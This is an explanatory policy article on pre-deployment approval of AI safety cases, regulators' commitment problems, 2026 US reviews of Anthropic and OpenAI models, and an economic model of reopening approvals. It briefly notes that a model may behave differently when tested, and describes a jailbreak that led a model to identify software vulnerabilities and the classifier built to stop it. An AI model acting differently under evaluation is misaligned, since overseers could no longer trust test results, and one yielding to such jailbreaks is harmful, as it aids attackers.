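# Regulatory approval of AI safety cases before deployment, and whether regulators can bind themselves to their approvals

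## What approving an AI safety case means

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries with dangerous equipment adopted it later. In the past few years, researchers, governments and AI companies have begun to recommend safety cases for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some proposals would legally bar developers from deploying a frontier model (making it available to users or putting it to real work) until a regulator had approved its safety case against criteria published beforehand.

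A rule of this kind creates a conflict. The developer has to spend heavily to meet the criteria and wants assurance that the approval will last. The public wants the regulator to be free to act on unforeseen dangers, and with AI models some dangers may appear only after release. Regulators of power companies, medicines and banks have long faced the question of how far they can and should bind themselves to an approval, and governments writing AI laws now face it too.

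### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They illustrate each part with a sketch of a case for a typical 2024 model, a network with a trillion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) that anyone with a free online account can use. They offer the sketch only to show the form and do not claim that such a case would be good enough to rely on.

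The scope of a safety case sets the conditions under which its argument holds. It covers the model, its training, its safeguards and who may use it, and it can have a time limit. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus further training that uses roughly a tenth of the original computation. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new case. An approval of such a case would therefore expire without anyone revoking it, like a licence with an expiry date.

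The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the probability that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must be below 1 in 10 million per year. No test can measure a probability that low directly, since a model at the limit would cause one such event every ten million years on average. The developer therefore has to argue indirectly that the risk is below the limit.

The sketch uses an inability argument, in which the developer names the abilities a model would need to cause a disaster, draws a red line for each, and claims that the model falls short of all of them. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe and ask whether the claims, if true, would together show that the objective is met. Buhl and colleagues expect this kind of argument to stop working as models improve and cross the red lines. A developer would then have to argue that safeguards keep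 a dangerous ability in check, that the model reliably refrains from harm, or that checks by other AI systems show it to be harmless. In 2024 no well-established method supported any of these arguments, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes the construction of safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

The evidence consists of test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, experts' views on where the red lines belong, and forecasts of how much the model could improve after release. Reviewers judge how well the evidence supports the claims and repeat some of the tests themselves. An unusual difficulty with AI is that a model may behave differently during a test, which would make good results weaker evidence.

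Engineers disagree about how much assurance a safety case gives. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Ziosi and colleagues object that the method was developed around mature technical systems and is less valuable where risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that its writers did not think of, so an approval covers only the known ones. A regulator would mostly want to reconsider an approval because of dangers it does not cover.

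### What a regulator can do with a safety case

A regulator can put the same document to four different uses, which give the developer very different degrees of assurance.

A regulator can simply receive the safety case for information, and the European Union's arrangement comes close to this. Developers who sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, write a report for the AI Office on each model that could pose large-scale risks before they put it on the market. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide for themselves whether to proceed. But if the regulator doesn't object, that doesn't mean it has approved the model. Following the guide is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act, and the European Commission's enforcement actions, including model recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according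 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under approval regulation, a developer may not release a product until the regulator has judged the required evidence and approved the release. Regulators of nuclear sites, petrochemical installations and railways already use safety cases in this way. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed introducing approval regulation for AI in stages. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

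Under a power to block, the developer may release the model without asking, unless the government steps in. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put a draft bill of this kind to US lawmakers in 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could stop a release if it found that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The government therefore has to show that the model is dangerous, whereas under approval regulation the developer has to show that it is safe enough. If the government merely did not block a release, it made no decision that the developer or anyone else could later hold it to.

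Finally, a regulator may review the safety case after release to judge whether the developer was negligent in deploying the model. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as a way to combine safety cases with liability. The developer then learns only afterwards whether its precautions were enough, unless the law provides a safe harbour, which legally protects a firm that has met a stated standard.

Lawmakers also have to decide at what point a developer must involve the regulator. A law that applies only once a model is released publicly would not cover internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that developed it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make that decision.

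### Acceptance criteria and detailed rules

Acceptance criteria are the conditions a safety case must meet for approval, and they are fixed before anyone judges the evidence. Older industries often state them as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

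AI developers mostly rely on their own capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company takes further precautions. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is only a rough guide to the likelihood and severity of harm. When a model crosses a threshold, some companies do not release it, while others apply stronger safeguards. A regulator who wanted to publish acceptance criteria for frontier models would have no agreed figure to adopt.

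Having no published criteria can be worse for a developer than having strict ones. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI strategy in the White House, wrote in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model cleared for general release in the United States. He added that the administration did not seem to know either, and he expected the government to refuse every request until some standard existed.

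Acceptance criteria leave the method to the developer, whereas detailed rules prescribe it, for instance by listing the safety tests a developer must run or the training techniques it must use. Buhl and colleagues argue that regulators may not know enough to write good rules for a technology that changes this fast, and that rules are slow to change, so they can lock in outdated practice. Rules also give developers no reason to do better than required. Safety cases leave developers, who know most about their own systems, to find and use whatever methods suit the model.

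Rules provide more legal certainty and consistency than safety cases. They are public and usually short enough for outsiders to check, a regulator can apply them equally to everyone, and a company can tell in advance whether it complies. Approval of a safety case depends heavily on the regulator's judgement. The review takes more work, outsiders may never see the confidential parts, and officials can more easily favour a company unfairly.

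On balance, Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI, mainly because the field moves quickly and only a handful of well-funded companies would bear the cost. Regulators could still prescribe particular safeguards, or turn the best practices they find in safety cases into rules for later models of similar capability. Experience in other industries suggests that safety cases fail without a capable review body. Such a body would itself need checks, such as an appeals process.

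Whether a regulator applies criteria or rules also affects how long an approval can be expected to last. If the regulator approved a model because it passed a listed test, everyone can see if the regulator goes back on that. But if it relied on an overall judgement that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year, a new official can judge the same evidence differently and maintain that the standard has not changed. The flexibility that makes safety cases attractive for AI therefore makes it harder to tell whether a regulator has kept a promise to stand by its approval.

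### The commitment problem

Economists know this problem well from public utilities. Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, use the example of a power plant. A regulator who wants the plant built has every reason to promise the company an electricity price that will repay the construction cost. Once the plant is built, the company cannot move it and has little choice but to run it at any price that covers fuel, wages and supplies. The regulator can then please consumers by cutting the price to that level. Keeping the promise has become inconvenient, although nobody has learned anything new about the plant. A company that foresees this may refuse to build, which hurts consumers too.

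Something like this happened in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, when state regulators refused to count some of the money spent on nuclear plants when they set prices, often because they judged that managers had spent it imprudently. Blackman and Zeckhauser cite a 1987 estimate that regulators had disallowed $2–3 billion, with more to come as companies finished other plants. Companies can also protect themselves without staying out altogether. *Price cap regulation with limited commitment* (Bouvard and Jullien, 2025) shows that a network operator may deliberately invest too little so that the regulator has a reason to leave its price cap alone.

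An AI developer could be in the same position as the power company. Suppose it wins approval after spending a year and a large sum, which it cannot recover, on safeguards and tests to meet a regulator's published criteria. If public opinion then turns against AI, the regulator can withdraw the approval and lose little by doing so. A developer that expects this will spend less on meeting the criteria or will not apply.

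The comparison with electricity is limited, because important information about a new product often arrives after approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) model this formally in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. One of their examples is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the US Federal Trade Commission approved in 2014 and challenged in a lawsuit six years later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the chance of a later review can deter a company from proposing something that would, on average, have been both profitable and good for society. But a regulator that gives up the review must leave a product in use even when it turns out to do harm.

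A regulator's promise encourages investment only if it is credible, meaning that others have reason to expect the regulator to keep it even when doing so becomes inconvenient. One such reason can be a binding commitment, which is a promise about future treatment that the law makes difficult or impossible to break. Another can be the regulator's own self-interest. Blackman and Zeckhauser think utility regulators kept their promises in the past mainly because they continued to need new investment.

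In AI policy, the word "commitment" more often refers to companies' voluntary pledges about their own conduct than to a regulator's binding commitments, which are the kind at issue in an approval regime. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had made such pledges in safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions the companies intend to adopt as their models become more capable.

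Regimes differ in how they divide the risk of a change of mind between developers and the public. Five questions bring the differences out:

1. Who approves: a specialised agency, a minister, a private body under government supervision, or nobody?
2. Against what criteria, and could the developer read them before it spent its money?
3. On what evidence, and who produced it?
4. On what grounds can the regulator reopen the approval, and can it go as far as withdrawal, which cancels the approval and takes the product out of use?
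5. Who bears the cost if it does?

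## US reviews of AI models before release in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market and had OpenAI restrict the release of one of its models. No law required either company to get approval before deployment, and officials had published no acceptance criteria. In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing later models and kept it confidential.

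### The executive order of 2 June

Officials worried that frontier models had become very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences first. The administration then drafted an order on government testing. An early draft would have made testing mandatory, and a draft that President Trump abandoned in May allowed 90 days for it. He did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

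The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing AI models. Developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities.

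That threshold determines only which models the government examines. The order sets no standard that those models must meet, and officials have no decision to make when the 30 days end. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing models because such overreach would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

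The refusal to create a licence does not limit the powers agencies have under other laws, which section 5 preserves. Section 5 also gives nobody a right that a court could enforce against the government, so a developer that shared its model and waited 30 days would have no promise to rely on. The Commerce Department could still use its powers over exports, and did so ten days later.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, had already warned that the government could use arrangements for choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was one such company. The Department of Defense had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

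### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

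On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

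The department cited national security without giving details. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Officials feared that unapproved users could use the cyber abilities Anthropic had meant to restrict.

The press reported other reasons. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration held that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning. Officials also worried that a partner with access to Mythos was too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an unnamed official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security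 systems. Anthropic could improve its safeguards or drop a partner, but it could do little about the government's security systems.

Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

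The legal basis was also new. Export controls are rules on what American companies may send abroad. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Lawyers at Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that they knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export.

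The argument over that last point concerns what users receive. They get Fable's answers but never see its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its code. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train a copy on large numbers of these answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled programs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from them. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive.

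On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

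In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards for future releases. It also offered earlier access to models and computing power for government research. The government made hardly any commitments to the company.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial concession on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had shown the model to the government over the previous month and had expected a staggered release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had requested the restrictions.

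The strongest version, Sol, did not reach the "critical" level for cyber ability in OpenAI's own safety framework, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and it accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a general release. But it objected to making this kind of government access process "the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the tools from users and defenders who needed them.

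CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. When a source described this to reporters as a green light from the administration, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said release decisions were entirely up to the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions.

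That was correct about the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's model. Later in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). A company may legally refuse a request backed by such a threat, but it has strong reasons to comply.

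### The confidential framework and later reviews

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework. Its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish the framework itself either, although it was unclassified. Officials went through the framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

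Outsiders know the contents only through unnamed people briefed on that meeting. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. During the 30 days, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. If this account is right, the review restricts internal deployment, which many other proposals do not, as Nolan (2026) observed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

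Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt from the review, including Chinese ones that come close to the best American models. Some developers of open models fear losing customers who prefer a model that looks government-approved. The review could therefore work as a seal of approval, even though it formally approves nothing.

People with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter federal AI rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini,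 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework's publication. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large developers had read the framework by then, but most open-source developers had not.

That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". CBS News noted that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even reveal that a review took place. Altman's remark shows that a leading developer was willing to take part, but not what Astra had to achieve or whether officials asked for changes.

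The reviews also affected testing abroad. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to wait for the American review. In October, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

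### The case for the government's approach and the case against it

The administration could point to the urgent danger of models that find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Such models had appeared within a few months, and Congress had assigned no agency to review them. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the department's handling of Anthropic as fast, saying officials had dealt with their concerns in two weeks. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. On this view, a voluntary review, with export controls available if needed, lets the government stop the rare dangerous model without burdening every developer with a licensing system.

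There is also a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. If officials published the tasks they use to measure a model's ability to attack computers, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. But this does not justify hiding the acceptance criteria. A driving examiner can tell candidates what they will have to do without revealing the route. The risk of publishing the tests also does not explain why the administration withheld a framework that it had not classified.

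Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who complained in June that nobody knew what a model had to do to pass, accepted that the security concerns were serious. Ball has a link to OpenAI, one of the companies affected, and noted in his Hyperdimensional essay that it did not represent OpenAI's view. He argued that each week of delay is expensive because a developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, and that developers need many real users to find out which safeguards work. He also doubted that the administration had the technical staff to write a good standard or would stick to one for long.

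Transformer, a publication on AI policy, accepted that the government may need to license dangerous models, but called the action against Fable arbitrary because officials followed no formal testing process and had agreed on no threshold beforehand. It also objected that they acted after customers had begun to depend on the model. Given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about safety or punishment. Published criteria would also have helped the government show that it would have treated another company's model the same way.

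Anthropic wanted a law that would let officials block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts". Several members of Congress wrote bills on government review of frontier models.

### Who decided, on what grounds and at whose expense

No model received formal approval, but in practice Lutnick decided about Anthropic's models, two White House offices set the terms for GPT-5.6, and the framework spreads the review among various officials. Kessler told Congress that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the interdepartmental review that an ordinary licence application receives. The only specialised testing body, CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By November it had no permanent leader, and its officials had recently been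 told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it money and attention.

Developers had no acceptance criteria to read before they spent their money. On 18 June, four members of the House from both parties asked Lutnick what standards he had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and what it would take to lift the restriction. In their letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked who would decide. Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak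 adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use such a grade to judge when a new finding is serious enough to act on, although the companies the grading system would apply to are drafting it.

The evidence came from a competitor's researchers, the developer and the government, and outsiders saw little of it. Kessler maintained that the department acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The testing centre has stopped publishing its reports on models. Under the executive order, developers provide access to a model but need not submit a safety case. Officials therefore never have to accept or reject a stated claim, such as that a model adds nothing to what attackers can already do. Without a recorded finding, nobody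 can later show that officials have changed their minds.

Lutnick left himself broad grounds to act again. In his letter of 26 June he reserved the right to change the list of institutions with access to Mythos "at any time". On 30 June he reserved the right to reconsider and require a licence again "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so, and Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal, as lawyers at Spencer Fane pointed out.

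The suspension left Anthropic without access to its newest models for 18 days, in the early months when a frontier model earns most. Customers lost a tool that some had built products on, and they had no say in the talks, which were conducted by private letter. The Spencer Fane lawyers noted that most contracts for AI services did not cover such a suspension. They advised customers to agree in advance on who pays when the government shuts down a model, and to ask their suppliers to show that they could switch to another model.

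The government had helped to test Fable before its release but had never approved it, so it had no approval to withdraw. Instead, it blocked the model after deployment, using a power improvised from export law. The case is therefore not evidence of how durable a formal approval would be. It does show how exposed a developer is when it has cooperated with the government without receiving a decision.

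Formal approval might not have protected Fable either. A jailbreak discovered after release is new information, and a regulator could reasonably insist on being free to act on it. The dispute was over whether this jailbreak revealed a danger that other models did not already pose, and an approval with clear grounds for reopening would at least have required officials to address that question. But the Commerce Department used its power over exports, which is separate from AI licensing. An AI regulator's promise to leave an approved model alone would not have stopped the department unless Congress had also limited that power.

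## When a regulator should promise not to reopen an approval

Even if a government could bind all its agencies, it would not always be wise to promise to leave an approved model alone. Ottaviani and Wickelgren worked out when such a promise does more good than harm. They had mergers, oil drilling and mortgages in mind, but the problem has the same structure for AI approvals.

### The two-period model

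A regulator decides whether to allow a product, and the firm then decides whether to release it. Neither knows yet how good or bad the product will be, though both know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If the firm releases it, everyone learns how good or bad it is during the first period. The regulator can then let the product continue into a second period or order the firm to withdraw it. If the firm doesn't release it, nobody learns how good or bad it is, and both the regulator and the firm get a payoff of zero.

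The model uses four quantities:

- *s* is the product's value to society per period, including the firm's profit. It is negative if the product does more harm than good.
- *p* is the firm's profit per period.
- *n* is the weight of the second period relative to the first. It is large if most of the product's life comes after the review.
- *k* is the reversal cost, which the firm pays if it has to withdraw the product.

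The regulator wants to maximize total welfare, so it counts the firm's reversal cost, *k*, as a loss to society. Leaving the product in use adds *n* × *s* to welfare and withdrawing it subtracts *k*, so the regulator reverses its approval when *s* is below −*k*/*n*. If *s* is between −*k*/*n* and zero, the product stays in use. In hindsight the regulator should have refused it, but withdrawing it now would reduce welfare by more than leaving it in use.

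Before the release, society and the firm can expect the following:

Expected welfare = E[*s*] + *n* × Pr(keep) × E[*s* | keep] − *k* × Pr(reverse)

Expected profit = E[*p*] + *n* × Pr(keep) × E[*p* | keep] − *k* × Pr(reverse)

E is a probability-weighted average, Pr is a probability, and "| keep" restricts the average to outcomes in which the regulator leaves the product in use. In each formula, the first term covers the first period, the second covers the later period if the product stays in use after the review, and the third is the expected cost of withdrawal.

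When expected welfare is positive but expected profit is negative, review deters a product worth having. Ottaviani and Wickelgren call this the chilling effect.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a product has *n* = 1 and *k* = 10. With probability 0.8 it turns out well, and society gains 10 per period while the firm earns 0.5. With probability 0.2 it turns out badly, and society loses 20 per period while the firm earns 4. The firm therefore earns more when the product is harmful, as with a merger that lets a company raise its prices.

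The regulator withdraws any product with a value below −10, so it would withdraw this one in the bad state. The firm expects to earn 1.2 in the first period (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4) and 0.4 in the second, when it earns money only in the good state. Its expected withdrawal cost is 2, which brings its expected total to −0.4, so it stays out and welfare is 0.

If the regulator promises not to reopen the approval, the firm expects 1.2 in each period, so it enters. Society's expected gain is 4 per period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), or 8 in total.

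Society does better still if the regulator keeps its power to withdraw the product but pays the firm at least 2 if it does. A payment of 2 is worth 0.4 to the firm in advance, just enough for it to break even. Welfare is then 4 from the first period plus 8 from the second, minus the expected withdrawal cost of 2, for a total of 10. The payment does not change the total, because the firm gains what taxpayers lose. A subsidy of 0.4 at the start would work equally well.

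Now suppose society loses 45 per period in the bad state instead of 20. The average value per period falls to −1, so the promise yields −2 and the regulator should not make it. Compensated withdrawal still yields 5.

| Regulator's policy | Firm's expected profit | Welfare if the bad state is −20 | Welfare if the bad state is −45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review without compensation | −0.4, so it stays out | 0 | 0 |
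| Promise not to reopen | 2.4 | 8 | −2 |
| Review, with 2 paid on withdrawal | 0, so it just enters | 10 | 5 |

Compensation gives the best result in both cases, and it needs to cover only a fifth of the reversal cost. Ottaviani and Wickelgren consider it the ideal solution but acknowledge that it may not be feasible. Their model leaves out the cost of raising the money and assumes that the firm knows no more than the regulator when it applies. A real developer that privately expected its AI system to fail the review would also welcome compensation, and might take less care to prevent the failure.

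### When the promise is worth making

With the other numbers unchanged, the promise helps only if the value of the bad state is between −10 and −40. If the harm is milder, the regulator would not withdraw the product anyway. If it is worse, the product's expected harm to society exceeds its expected benefit unless it can be withdrawn. Ottaviani and Wickelgren derive a similar range for a project such as a dam or an oil well that will do either no environmental damage or a great deal. A small chance of a very large disaster can therefore rule out a blanket promise.

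They also prove that review can deter a socially valuable product only if two conditions hold. First, the firm's expected profit with free reversal must be lower than the expected social value with free reversal. Second, average profit must be lower than average social value among the outcomes that the regulator would leave alone. In the example, expected profit with free reversal is 1.6 and expected social value is 12. In the outcome that the regulator would leave alone, the firm earns 0.5 and society gains 10.

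A promise not to reopen an approval makes sense only if much of the benefit of a good product goes to people other than the firm. A higher reversal cost hurts society more than it hurts the firm. Both lose when a withdrawal becomes more expensive, but the firm also gains because the regulator withdraws fewer products. So if the firm's expected gain from a release were at least as large as society's when reversal was free, it would remain so at any higher cost. The firm would then release every product worth having without a promise.

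The firm must also be close to staying out. In a numerical example in the paper, social value is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 1, and profit falls as social value rises. The promise matters only if a product with no net social value would earn the firm between about 0.063 and 0.113 per period. A less profitable firm would stay out even with the promise, and a more profitable one would enter without it.

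Developers of frontier models may well be in the more profitable group. The largest ones kept releasing models after the US government suspended Anthropic's in June 2026, so the risk of another suspension did not drive them from the market. That risk could still have discouraged smaller developers from entering or staying, or discouraged spending on safeguards that pay off only if an approval lasts.

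Keeping the power to reopen also lets a regulator approve riskier products than it could if it promised not to. When the bad state is −45, the product does harm on average, but approving it is still worthwhile because the regulator can withdraw it if it turns out badly. This holds as long as reversal costs less than 35 and the firm receives enough compensation to enter. If the second period counts double, the limit on the reversal cost rises to 75. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that the limit also rises when the outcomes are more spread out around the same average. Because the outcomes of AI products are highly uncertain, this strengthens the case for keeping the power to reopen.

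### Promising a lenient standard

A regulator that cannot pay compensation may do better to promise that it will withdraw only the most harmful products than to give up review altogether. It would then tolerate products that are somewhat too harmful.

Suppose the bad state of −20 comes in two equally likely forms, −12 and −28. Ordinary review would remove the product in both, so the firm would again stay out. If the regulator promises to remove the product only at −28, the firm expects a profit of 1 and enters. Welfare is 9.8, compared with 8 under a complete promise and 10 with compensation. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a lower cut-off of this kind is the best policy if profit falls in a sufficiently regular way as social value rises. The cut-off should be just low enough for the firm to break even.

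This promise is much harder to make credible. Anyone can see whether a regulator has withdrawn a product it approved, but outsiders can hardly tell which standard it applied, as with an overall judgement of a safety case. At −12, the regulator would save 12 by withdrawing the product and lose only 10, so it would be tempted to break its promise. It could then claim that it had found the harm to be 28.

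The regulator could make the standard easier to check by tying reopening to a measurable event, such as a specified test result. But it would then have to know in advance which events indicate serious harm.

### How review changes firms' behaviour

Review can also make firms behave better after they enter the market. Suppose only the firm learns the product's true value, but the regulator can observe something the firm does, such as the price a merged company charges. If the regulator breaks up companies that charge more than a set limit, those with the most harmful mergers will charge what they like and accept the break-up. Those with the best mergers would have charged less than the limit anyway, but those in between will keep their prices down to avoid being broken up.

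In the most favourable equilibrium, the regulator undoes exactly the mergers it would have undone with full information, and consumers pay less in the meantime. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook may have limited the forwarding of WhatsApp messages to win goodwill in this way. A promise not to reopen approvals would remove this incentive. The regulator might do better by promising to be stricter than it will later want to be.

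This disciplining effect occurs only if firms with better products gain more from staying on the market. If the most harmful products are the most profitable, their makers have the strongest reason to feign restraint, and the regulator learns nothing from it. The chilling effect is most likely when harmful products are more profitable.

AI models could follow either pattern. A model that makes many mistakes is bad for both its users and its developer. But if a model is very good at finding flaws in software, the ability that makes it dangerous may also attract paying customers. The case for a promise is stronger for the second kind of model, as long as the danger is not too great.

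### Making an approval expensive to reverse

Firms can protect themselves from review by raising the reversal cost. In the original example, a firm that raised it from 10 to just over 20 would no longer have to fear withdrawal, because the regulator would lose more by withdrawing the approval than by letting it stand. The firm would then have the protection of a promise even though the regulator had refused to make one. Facebook, for instance, began to integrate its platform with WhatsApp's, which would make the two harder to separate.

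Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm free to choose the reversal cost sets it higher than is best for society. The firm does not always set it as high as it can, because it bears that cost if the regulator withdraws the product anyway. The regulator could threaten to withdraw any product whose reversal cost the firm had inflated, but it would have to specify the proper cost in advance. Compensating the firm for withdrawal helps only if the payment is large. With a payment of 2, the firm in the example would still lose 8 and forgo a profit of 4, so it would want to avoid withdrawal. It would be indifferent only if the payment were 14.

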